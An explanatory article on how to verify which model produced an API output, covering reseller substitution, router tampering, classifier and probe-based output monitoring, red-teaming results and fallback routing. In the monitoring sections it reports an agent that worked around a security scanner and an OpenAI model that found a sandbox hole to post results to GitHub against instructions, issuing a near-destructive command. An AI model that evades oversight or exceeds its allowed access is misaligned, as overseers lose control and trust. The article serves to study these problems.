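# Verifying which model produced an AI output, and what output monitoring can and cannot show

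## How a request reaches a model, and what can be swapped on the way

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use the strongest models through a company that hosts them. They send the company a prompt over the internet and receive an answer with a model name, such as "Claude Opus 5" or "GPT-6 Astra". That name is the company's claim, and an ordinary answer contains nothing that ties it to the model that produced it. Anyone who wants to check the claim needs other evidence: statistical tests on many answers, watermarks or signatures, a repeat of the computation, special hardware, or a cryptographic proof.

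Many deployments also have an output monitor, a program (often itself a language model) that reads the deployed model's outputs, usually with the prompts, and scores them for harm. Monitoring and verification often start from the same text, but a monitor can correctly flag a dangerous answer without establishing which model wrote it.

### One request, there and back

A programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. The assistant, an application on her laptop, adds to her request a system prompt (standing instructions that users normally don't see), some of her files, a list of tools the model may call, the settings for generating text, and the name of a model. It sends all this to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves a model under a given name. Switching to another provider can require changing only the address in a configuration file.

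The address to which an application sends its requests may belong to the company that made the model. Often it belongs to a router, an intermediary that passes requests on to one of several models or providers. (Relay, gateway and proxy mean much the same thing.) *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence. The router checks the application's key, picks an account from its pool of provider accounts, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the answer as it streams back and counts the tokens for the bill. The connections from application to router and from router to provider are encrypted separately, so the router holds the prompt, the answer and every tool call as readable text. It can change any of them, and the application cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute.

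A few routers abuse this position. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement by Liu and colleagues of 428 commodity routers, of which 9 (about 2%) injected malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4%) abused credentials in transit. Even these rates are a concern when the assistant has permission to run whatever command comes back.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts format conversion, caching and user-accepted fallbacks as normal operation. The study also found that, for identical requests, five of the 20 relays it examined reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Those relays may have added long hidden instructions or only inflated the count, and outsiders cannot tell which from the bill. If a request passes through several intermediaries, a faulty answer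 does not show which of them caused the fault.

At the end of the chain, the provider's server groups the request with other customers' requests and runs it on a machine that holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Only the operator of that machine can directly know which weights processed the request, and the operator may know very little about the programmer.

| Party | What it sees | What it could change |
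|---|---|---|
| User | Her own words, the displayed answer, the displayed model name | Her prompt |
| Application | Her words, the system prompt, the response it receives | Instructions, settings, the model it requests, what it displays |
| Router or reseller | The whole request and response in plain text | Instructions, settings, the model, the answer, token counts, the model name |
| Provider | The request as the last intermediary forwarded it, and the computation | The weights, their precision, added instructions, the answer and its label |

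### What happens inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The server then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process. Lowering a setting called temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At temperature zero, the server always takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

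So a model does not have *an* answer to a prompt. It has a probability for every possible answer. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, that probability is a product:

P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) · P(y₂|x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

These products quickly become tiny, so engineers add logarithms instead. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, about −0.69 for a probability of one half and −4.6 for one in a hundred. Log-probabilities are valuable to an auditor because they show how close other tokens came to being chosen, while the text shows only the chosen token. Access to them varies by provider. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for the top 20 candidates, while Anthropic returned none.

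Quantization makes a model harder to check. It means storing the weights (or the intermediate values) with fewer bits to save memory and time. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 70 at 8 bits. The smaller copy behaves much like the original, but its probabilities are slightly different.

The other is nondeterminism, which means that the same model on the same input can give slightly different numbers from one run to the next. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 plus 8 rounds to 1010. Different hardware, or a different batch of neighbouring requests, changes the order of many such additions. This usually has no visible effect,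 but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied it can change which one is chosen, and the two texts diverge from that token on. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various services hosting two small open models, with greedy decoding, and compared the answers with those from their own copies. The answers never matched exactly. They attributed this, probably rightly, to nondeterminism on the chips and to differences between the providers' software. Either can prevent an exact match, so a mismatch does not show that a provider swapped the model.

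### What "the same model" means

In the looser sense, model identity means the weights that produced an output and their numerical precision. A stricter sense adds the system prompt and the sampling settings. A router can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, by inserting instructions or raising the temperature. A customer who then complains that "this isn't the model I paid for" may be right only in the stricter sense.

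Cai and colleagues' notation covers both. P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the claimed model, the one the provider says answered the request, gives answer y to prompt x. P_alt(y|x) is the same probability for a substitute, and P_actual(y|x) is the probability for whatever the endpoint serves. P_actual equals P_spec on all the prompts users send if the provider is honest, but differs on at least some of them under substitution.

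A provider can also substitute for only a share of requests. Let ρ be that share. (Cai and colleagues write p for the genuine share, so ρ = 1 − p.) Then

P_actual(y|x) = (1 − ρ) · P_spec(y|x) + ρ · P_alt(y|x)

and, after subtracting P_spec from both sides,

P_actual(y|x) − P_spec(y|x) = ρ · [P_alt(y|x) − P_spec(y|x)]

The difference an auditor can see is proportional to ρ, the share of requests sent to the substitute. Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of the claimed model's answers and 60% of the substitute's. The auditor would see it in 60% of answers under full substitution, but in only 42% when ρ = 0.1, and a two-point difference is easy to mistake for chance. ρ can also vary between prompts. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends them to the genuine model, so that ρ is zero for an auditor who uses those questions and close to one for everybody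 else.

The honest condition compares distributions of answers, not weights. Running the right weights under a secretly altered system prompt therefore violates it, and running the wrong weights would satisfy it if they happened to produce the same distribution. That second case is only a theoretical concern for two unrelated models, but a good quantized copy comes fairly close to matching the original's distribution.

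### Kinds of substitution

The obvious swap is a smaller model from the same family, such as one with 8 billion weights when the customer is paying for one with 70 billion. Cai and colleagues also list a quantized copy, a fine-tuned copy (the same model after further training on other data) and a model from a different family. A provider can make any of these swaps for only some requests.

Substitutions also include version changes, which are not always downgrades. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to proprietary models without documenting where the requests go. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) At two of the three services they audited closely, an endpoint sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash gave answers that resembled those of the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. In other cases, a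 request for DeepSeek's reasoning model seemed to reach its non-reasoning model, and an endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues treat these matches of style as evidence of substitution, not proof.

The last pair shows why a customer might never notice a swap. Zhang and colleagues separately ran Qwen2.5-7B on two standard tests. It scored 42.93% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.61% for the official GPT-4o-mini. The gap was clear only on the AIME 2025 competition math problems, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.44%.

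Whether a provider behaved badly in substituting a model depends on what it disclosed and what it intended. A reseller that bills for an expensive model and runs a cheaper one is dishonest. A provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a less busy variant without telling anyone, or an engineer may load the wrong version by accident. The customer still gets the wrong model, but nobody planned to cheat her. Other substitutions are part of the product, as when the terms announce a fallback model or a router advertises that it picks the model for each question. P_actual can be exactly the same in all three cases, so output tests cannot tell them apart.

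### The market in resold access

Reselling access to models can be legitimate, and services such as OpenRouter do it openly. A murkier part of the trade exists because frontier models are expensive and their makers do not offer them everywhere. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the Chinese part of this trade in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in May 2026. Developers there buy access to Anthropic's Claude models through "transfer stations" for as little as a tenth of the official price. Account merchants supply the stations with registrations, and secondary resellers buy wholesale from the stations and repackage the access for individual customers. Most participants run only one or two links of the chain, so the seller a customer deals with may not know what happens further up.

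In August 2026 Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, published an analysis of more than half a dozen such services found through underground forums and messaging platforms. One of them, Poison Claude, offered four Claude models at 5–15% of the official price per token. Its operators explained on their website that they could offer the discount by pooling cloud accounts that came with bonus credit, such as the US$100 Amazon gives new customers, and routing each request to one of those accounts out of the customer's sight. A customer paid in cryptocurrency, received a key, and changed a few settings so that Anthropic's coding tool sent its requests to Poison Claude. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

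According to Okta, Poison Claude passes its customers' prompts on to Anthropic and returns the answers. Okta lists "bait and switch", selling a cheaper model under a frontier model's name, among the risks of this market, but it reports no test for substitution at Poison Claude. The low price is weak evidence of substitution, because an operator who gets genuine tokens for almost nothing has little need to fake them. In Wu and colleagues' first round of tests, three of the ten cheap relays showed no flagged difference from the official models, while two of the ten that charged full price or more did show one. Qian also reports a claim from Chinese developers that the real profit lies in selling logs of the conversations as training data, though she could not verify how common this is. If it is common, operators have a reason to serve the real model, because logs from a cheap imitation would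 be worth much less to someone who wants to train on Claude's answers.

There are incentives the other way too. Qian describes how a station can accept a request for Claude Opus 4.7, send it to a smaller Claude model or to a Chinese one, and relabel the result. Some resellers get their tokens by hijacking other companies' badly built support chatbots, according to Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026). A buyer's question would then go to whatever model the chatbot's owner pays for, possibly under the owner's customer-support instructions.

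Another service in Okta's analysis shows that the data accompanying a response is little help in tracing where it came from. Ecomagent's website displayed a sample response whose identifier contained "vrtx", a sign that it had come through Google's cloud platform. When Okta tested the service, none of the responses had "vrtx" in their identifiers. The route may have changed, or the sample may have been out of date. Whatever the reason, the operator can rewrite the identifier, along with everything else in the response, before it reaches the customer.

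### Who needs to know

A paying user can lose more than the price difference. Zhang and colleagues put questions from MedQA, a test based on the American medical licensing exam, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The official endpoint got 83.82% right, and the resold ones about 37%. Whatever the cause, someone who relied on the published score would have expected far more correct answers than the resold endpoints gave.

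A safety evaluator's findings describe whichever model answered her. If she tested the official model and an application's requests go to a different one, her results are little evidence about that application. Testing through a reseller can also misrepresent the official model. With one method of disguising harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues measured a harmfulness score of 0.90 for the official Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.67 through the resellers, so an evaluator who had used a reseller would have reported the model as safer than it is. They traced 17 of these services to the code behind 187 academic papers, although they do not show that any particular paper's conclusions are wrong.

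An incident investigator starts with a harmful output and tries to trace who requested it. If the reseller did use the claimed model, the provider's logs lead to the reseller's account and network address, not to the actual user. Kirk (2026) points out in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that stolen accounts make this worse, since the trail then leads to the victim of the theft. If the reseller used some other model, the claimed model's provider has no record of the request.

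Such a case raises three easily confused questions that need separate evidence: whether the output did harm, who issued it, and which model computed it. Monitoring addresses the first. The second concerns provenance, the recorded or embedded history of an output, including who issued it, with what system, and what anyone changed afterwards. The third is model identity. Suppose that Claude returns a correct command to install a software package and a reseller alters one letter, so that the programmer installs malware. The output is harmful and the reseller issued it in that form, but the claimed model worked correctly. Now suppose that the reseller sends the question to Qwen instead and presents its good answer as Claude's. Monitoring would find nothing harmful to flag, even though the answer is attributed to the wrong model.

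## How output monitoring detects harm

A provider that runs an output monitor has to decide what text the monitor reads, how it scores that text, and how high a score must be to trigger action. These decisions determine which harms the monitor can detect.

### What the monitor reads

A monitor can check the prompt before the model writes anything. This stops a bad request early, but the monitor has to predict what the answer would contain. Checking the full answer removes the need to predict, but many services stream the answer while the model is still writing, so the user would read it before the monitor had checked it. As a compromise, the monitor usually scores the partial answer repeatedly as it grows and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

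*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, described a system with one monitor for prompts and another for streaming outputs. The output monitor did not have access to the prompt, and without it, an answer like "use the second one, and heat it slowly" could be about soup or a nerve agent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaced the two monitors with an "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt and then scores each new stretch of the answer together with the prompt.

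A monitor has much more to check when a model works as an agent. A coding assistant opens files, searches the web and runs commands, and any of these can bring in dangerous material. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. A programmer can therefore trigger the monitor with something she never typed, such as a malware sample in her project folder.

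A model's written reasoning can be the most revealing text to monitor. OpenAI found one agent that had worked around a security scanner and had stated in its reasoning that it was taking those steps to do so. But a monitor run by an outside developer may not have access to the reasoning. Anthropic gives customers summaries of Claude's reasoning and uses a classifier to block requests to reproduce the original.

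Determined people do sometimes evade monitors, whatever the monitors read.

### From text to score

Most monitors are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Anthropic's are language models trained further on labelled examples. Another model generates these examples, large numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, from a "constitution", which here means a written set of rules about what content is allowed. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. When the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifier. The finished classifier scores each exchange from 0 to 1, as an estimate of the probability that it is harmful.

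Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. A cheaper method uses the numbers that the guarded model computes anyway. For each token, a language model produces long lists of intermediate values, called activations, before it arrives at the probabilities for the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a score:

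score at token t = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, W for the learned weights and b for a learned constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of −4 gives about 0.02. The sum passed to σ is called a logit.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. Only whoever runs the guarded model can use a probe, because nobody else has access to the model's activations.

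A single odd token can briefly raise a raw probe's score, and in a streaming system one false alarm ends the whole answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in deployment.

They also had to deal with a mismatch in the labels. Each training example has one label for the entire exchange, but the probe must give a score after every token. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that shared paragraph, since half of the examples containing it are labelled harmful. Their solution gives each token's error a weight that depends on the averaged logit z̄ₜ at that token:

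wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the exchange (leaving out the first few, which lack a full window) and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A token that the probe already rates as harmless gets almost no weight, so the opening paragraph can keep its low score. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a lot of weight, and training pushes it down hard.

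On about 7,000 stored exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information, the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. That nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange, and the classifier also scores any exchange whose probe score is high enough. The combined logit is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

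### Where to draw the line

A classifier's score can trigger a refusal only once someone has set a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also interrupts more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues mostly set each threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. Using the same refusal rate makes different classifiers comparable, though the choice of 0.1% is a judgement about how much annoyance users will tolerate.

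Anthropic was willing to annoy users far more when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. At first it blocked almost all biology questions because it thought the model could give real help to somebody developing a biological weapon, as it explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The day after the launch, asking "What is protein?" was enough to move a user to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

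Some harmful and harmless requests look alike because they involve the same science. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask for help with that sort of work in identical words. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a "safety margin."

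In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's own tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often after the change. Unlike moving the threshold alone, retraining can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gave no figure for how many it misses, so outsiders know very little about how the change affected protection.

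### Why most flags are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare enough. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95% of harmful requests but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. So only about 0.9% of its flags (95 of roughly 10,095) are correct.

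In general, if r is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are true = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·f)

When r is this small, f matters much more than c. Halving f would remove 5,000 false flags, while raising c from 95% to 100% would add five true ones.

A second stage works because harmful requests make up a much larger share of flagged requests than of all requests. A slower, better classifier that checks only the flagged requests might, for example, confirm 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirm 1% of the harmless ones.

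| | Harmful | Harmless | True share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flags after one stage | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Flags after two stages | about 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

Adding the second stage also means five more missed cases. The improvement depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the same chemistry homework confuses both, the second stage might confirm 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, and then only about 4% of the remaining flags would be true. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on their attack data, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked so well.

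The first stage can flag requests liberally because a flag only leads to a closer look. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" trial, which scores requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. For 10 million requests, that is 550,000 sent to the second stage and 5,000 refused. If harmful requests were as rare as in the example, only 2% of those refusals would be correct, even if the system caught all 100 harmful requests.

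### How well the classifiers withstand attack

The best published evidence on robustness comes from red-teaming, in which people are paid to try to break a system. For the Constitutional Classifiers, participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A breach counted as high-risk if the same approach drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design and compared it with three newer ones.

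| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk breaches | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output monitors (2025) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

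The drop in compute is large and fairly easy to believe, but the robustness figures are harder to interpret. If the newest design were exactly as weak as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they surely weren't. The guarded model, the reward scheme and some of the questions also changed between rounds. All three newer designs did better than the old one, so the improvement is probably real, but one breach is too few to rank the newer designs.

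Cunningham and colleagues contrast their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original 2025 system, which also added 23% to the cost of running the model. But their own rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so much of the apparent improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture.

A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets a system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. No participant found one against the final system. Participants in the reward program also found none against the two-stage design without a probe, but expert testers outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Attacks on the final system totaled an estimated 1,736 hours, which is a serious test, though a well-funded group could spend longer.

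### What happens after a flag

The mildest response is a delay. OpenAI holds some answers from its GPT-5.6 models while an additional check runs, then either continues or tells the user that it can't show the content. OpenAI says on its help page that seeing such a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation, which is the right thing to tell users given the arithmetic above.

A refusal can come before the answer starts or partway through it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response then carries a refusal marker and usually names a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. Developers should discard any partial answer. When a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it if the category is biology, frontier model development or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, because it measures few false positives there. It doesn't charge for such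 refusals in cybersecurity, which suggests that the cybersecurity classifier still flags many harmless requests.

A provider can also act against the account. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns developers that the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and that this may sometimes happen to legitimate security researchers. With a single-stage monitor like the one in the example, a reviewer would read more than a hundred flagged requests for each harmful one, so it makes sense to save reviews and access limits for accounts with several flags.

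### Harms that appear only across many requests

Some harmful projects consist of requests that look ordinary on their own. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competitors.

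Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the three campaigns together involved over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusually busy. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business might want. It became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

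Finding this requires comparing data across requests and accounts, which is impossible for a monitor that scores each conversation and then discards it. Anthropic looked for repetition, shared payment methods, and accounts whose traffic rose and fell together. It used network addresses and request metadata to work out who was behind the accounts. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also noticed that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

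All of this is Anthropic's own account, and outsiders don't have the logs. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by the time its article appeared. The evidence for coordinated extraction seems strong as described, but the attribution to particular companies is harder for anyone else to check.

Resold access makes such analysis harder because a reseller's account combines requests from many customers. Anthropic says one proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid its distillation requests by mixing them with unrelated ones. Banning an account achieved little because another replaced it.

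OpenAI uses a simpler kind of account history for GPT-5.6. If an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily apply additional checks to all of that account's requests to the two larger models. Account history can reveal a pattern that no single request would show, but the additional checks may delay unrelated requests, such as a security researcher's request for help with a cover letter.

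Long-running agents create the same problem within a single task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During an internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, although the test's public instructions said to submit them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox meant to keep it off the outside network, then submitted its results to GitHub. Each command in such a run may look like ordinary troubleshooting, so someone has to compare the whole sequence with the model's instructions to see the problem.

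After several incidents, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the entire run so far. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This suits an agent that has strayed from its task, but it would not stop a user who wanted the agent to break into a system.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gave no counts, and the replays could not reproduce every incident because the model behaves somewhat differently on each run. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the "low severity" rating somewhat understates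 the risk.

### Harms that the text does not show

A thief can send a customer the same polite email that a real supplier would send to request future payments to a new bank account. A monitor can't distinguish the fraud from the routine request because the words are identical. Someone learns of the harm only when the payment goes missing, and the provider learns of it only if a victim, a bank or an investigator traces the email back to the model.

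Bad advice can be equally hard to spot. The resold endpoints in the previous section that got only about 37% of medical exam questions right still gave ordinary-looking answers. A monitor trained to detect weapons or malware content isn't designed to flag wrong medical answers, and one trained to check medical facts would need a way to determine the right answers.

Companies therefore combine monitoring with other sources of information. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it listed automated monitoring alongside safety training, restricted access and enforcement that draws on threat intelligence (information about known attackers and their methods) (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's investigation into distillation also used outside evidence. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched its public product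 plans.

The GitHub incident shows that an output can spread after it leaves the monitored system. OpenAI quickly closed the model's submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same problem. The spread was harmless and probably useful, but OpenAI could only have learned of it by looking at GitHub, because none of it appeared in the original model's outputs.

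### When a flag changes which model answers

Several providers now send flagged requests to a weaker model, usually called a fallback. This keeps the provider's strongest model off risky tasks while still giving the user an answer. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, suspicious requests to GPT-5.3-Codex go to the less capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic does something similar for several of its models, and the fallback depends on the subject.

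| Requested model | Subject of the flag | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | GPT-5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Biology and chemistry with possible harmful uses | Claude Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses, frontier model development | Claude Opus 5 |

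Not every flag leads to a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked instead. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI offers users a retry on a faster, less capable model and promises that this control won't switch models without telling them.

Which model answers can depend on the account as well as the request. A security professional who has verified her identity through OpenAI's trusted-access program can keep using GPT-5.3-Codex for work that OpenAI would route to GPT-5.2 if another customer requested it. Two people may therefore select the same model, type the same question and get answers from different models without anyone breaking a rule.

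According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic put fallbacks from Fable 5 at under 5% of sessions at launch. Fallbacks have a much larger effect on the affected subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because Opus 4.8 does the work. Someone who sees "Fable 5" above such a score could easily mistake it for a measure of Fable 5's own ability.

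Anthropic's apps show the customer a notice of the switch and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have turned on fallback, in which case the response includes the name of the model that answered and a record of each attempt. OpenAI's request logs also show the responding model, but when the rerouting began, only an early test version of its command-line tool displayed a notice.

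When a Claude model declines partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already written. The label at the start of the stream still shows the original model, so a program that reads only that label will wrongly attribute the fallback model's text to the original. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic's server may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, even if the new question is harmless. Those answers have no handover marker, because no model declined those requests, but the response does identify the model that wrote them.

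*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry and left it out of the answer text. Independent evaluators who wanted a score for Fable 5 alone had to search the logs and remove the tasks that Opus 4.8 had completed.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was initially designed to give weakened answers, without telling the user, when it detected requests about building frontier AI models. Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious, partly because they could no longer tell whether a poor answer reflected the model's ability or a hidden restriction. The company apologised the day after the launch and replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback to an Opus model.

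## Why monitoring cannot show which model answered

A customer who suspects a swap has much the same problem as the researchers who complained about Fable 5. She has only the text and the provider's claim about which model wrote it, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. An output monitor doesn't help her, and neither would a better one. The argument for this is short:

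1. A monitor reads only text.
2. Different models can produce the same text, and anyone can copy it or pass it on.
3. So a text does not settle where it came from. At most, it makes some origins more likely than others.

There are exceptions along the way, and "more likely" needs some mathematics before it means much.

### What the monitor has to go on

Some monitors, such as the linear probes in the previous section, read the guarded model's activations instead of its text. A probe trained on one model would probably produce meaningless scores on another, so an engineer who loaded the wrong weights by accident might notice. But anyone who can run a probe can also check which weights are loaded. Everyone else sees at most the score, and has to trust the operator that it came from a probe.

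Monitors that compare accounts also use payment details and network addresses. These describe the person asking, and they would be the same whichever model replied. The prompt doesn't help either, since the user wrote it before any model had answered. (In a long conversation her later prompts react to earlier answers, but then any information about the model comes from those answers.)

### One text, many possible sources

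Almost any model will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France in one word, so the answer alone cannot show which model wrote it.

Coding assistants and other agents produce a lot of output like this. According to *AgentProv* (2026), when a model calls a tool, the serving systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and others discard the text and expose only the structured action. The application might receive only an instruction to open a particular file, and many models would have given the same instruction.

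Long texts rarely match by chance, but a dishonest reseller can pay for one answer from the real model, store it, and return it to the next customer who asks something similar. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for cryptographic proofs of individual responses, lists such replays among the ways a provider could save money. The second customer receives text that the claimed model wrote, but nobody ran the model on her request.

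If a test examines only the text and accepts an answer from the claimed model, it must also accept the same words when a reseller stored them last week, a person typed them out, or another model happened to produce them. The test receives the same input in every case, so it gives the same verdict. More computing power or a cleverer test makes no difference. Watermarks and signatures add something that outsiders find hard to forge, but a copy of the output includes that addition too.

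### How much one answer can tell

A text can still be evidence. Suppose an auditor receives one answer to a prompt x, and a coin flip has decided whether it comes from the claimed model or from a substitute. Suppose, generously, that she knows both models' probabilities for every possible answer. She picks a set A of answers for which she will guess "claimed model", and guesses "substitute" for all the others. Her chance of being right is

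½ · P_spec(A|x) + ½ · [1 − P_alt(A|x)] = ½ + ½ · [P_spec(A|x) − P_alt(A|x)]

To do as well as possible, she puts into A every answer that the claimed model gives with higher probability than the substitute does. The difference in the last bracket then reaches its largest possible value, which statisticians call the total variation distance, or TV:

TV = ½ · Σ |P_spec(y|x) − P_alt(y|x)|

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. TV is 0 when the two models give every answer with the same probability, and 1 when they never give the same answer. So

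best chance of being right = ½ + TV/2

Suppose the claimed model opens 20% of its answers with a heading, the substitute opens 80% with one, and their answers are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.6. An auditor who guesses "substitute" when she sees a heading and "claimed model" when she doesn't will be right 80% of the time. That is quite good for a single answer, but a 20% error rate is too high to support an accusation of fraud.

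The total variation distance (TV) between two models' outputs depends on the prompt as well as on the models. It is close to zero when the prompt asks for the capital of France. When the prompt asks for a long essay, the TV between two unrelated models can be close to 1, because small differences in wording add up over hundreds of tokens. It is usually smaller between a model and its quantized copy.

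Partial substitution makes the auditor's task much harder. She now wants to know whether the endpoint is honest or sends a share ρ of requests to the substitute. The difference between P_actual and P_spec is ρ times the difference between P_alt and P_spec, for every answer, so the distance shrinks by the same factor:

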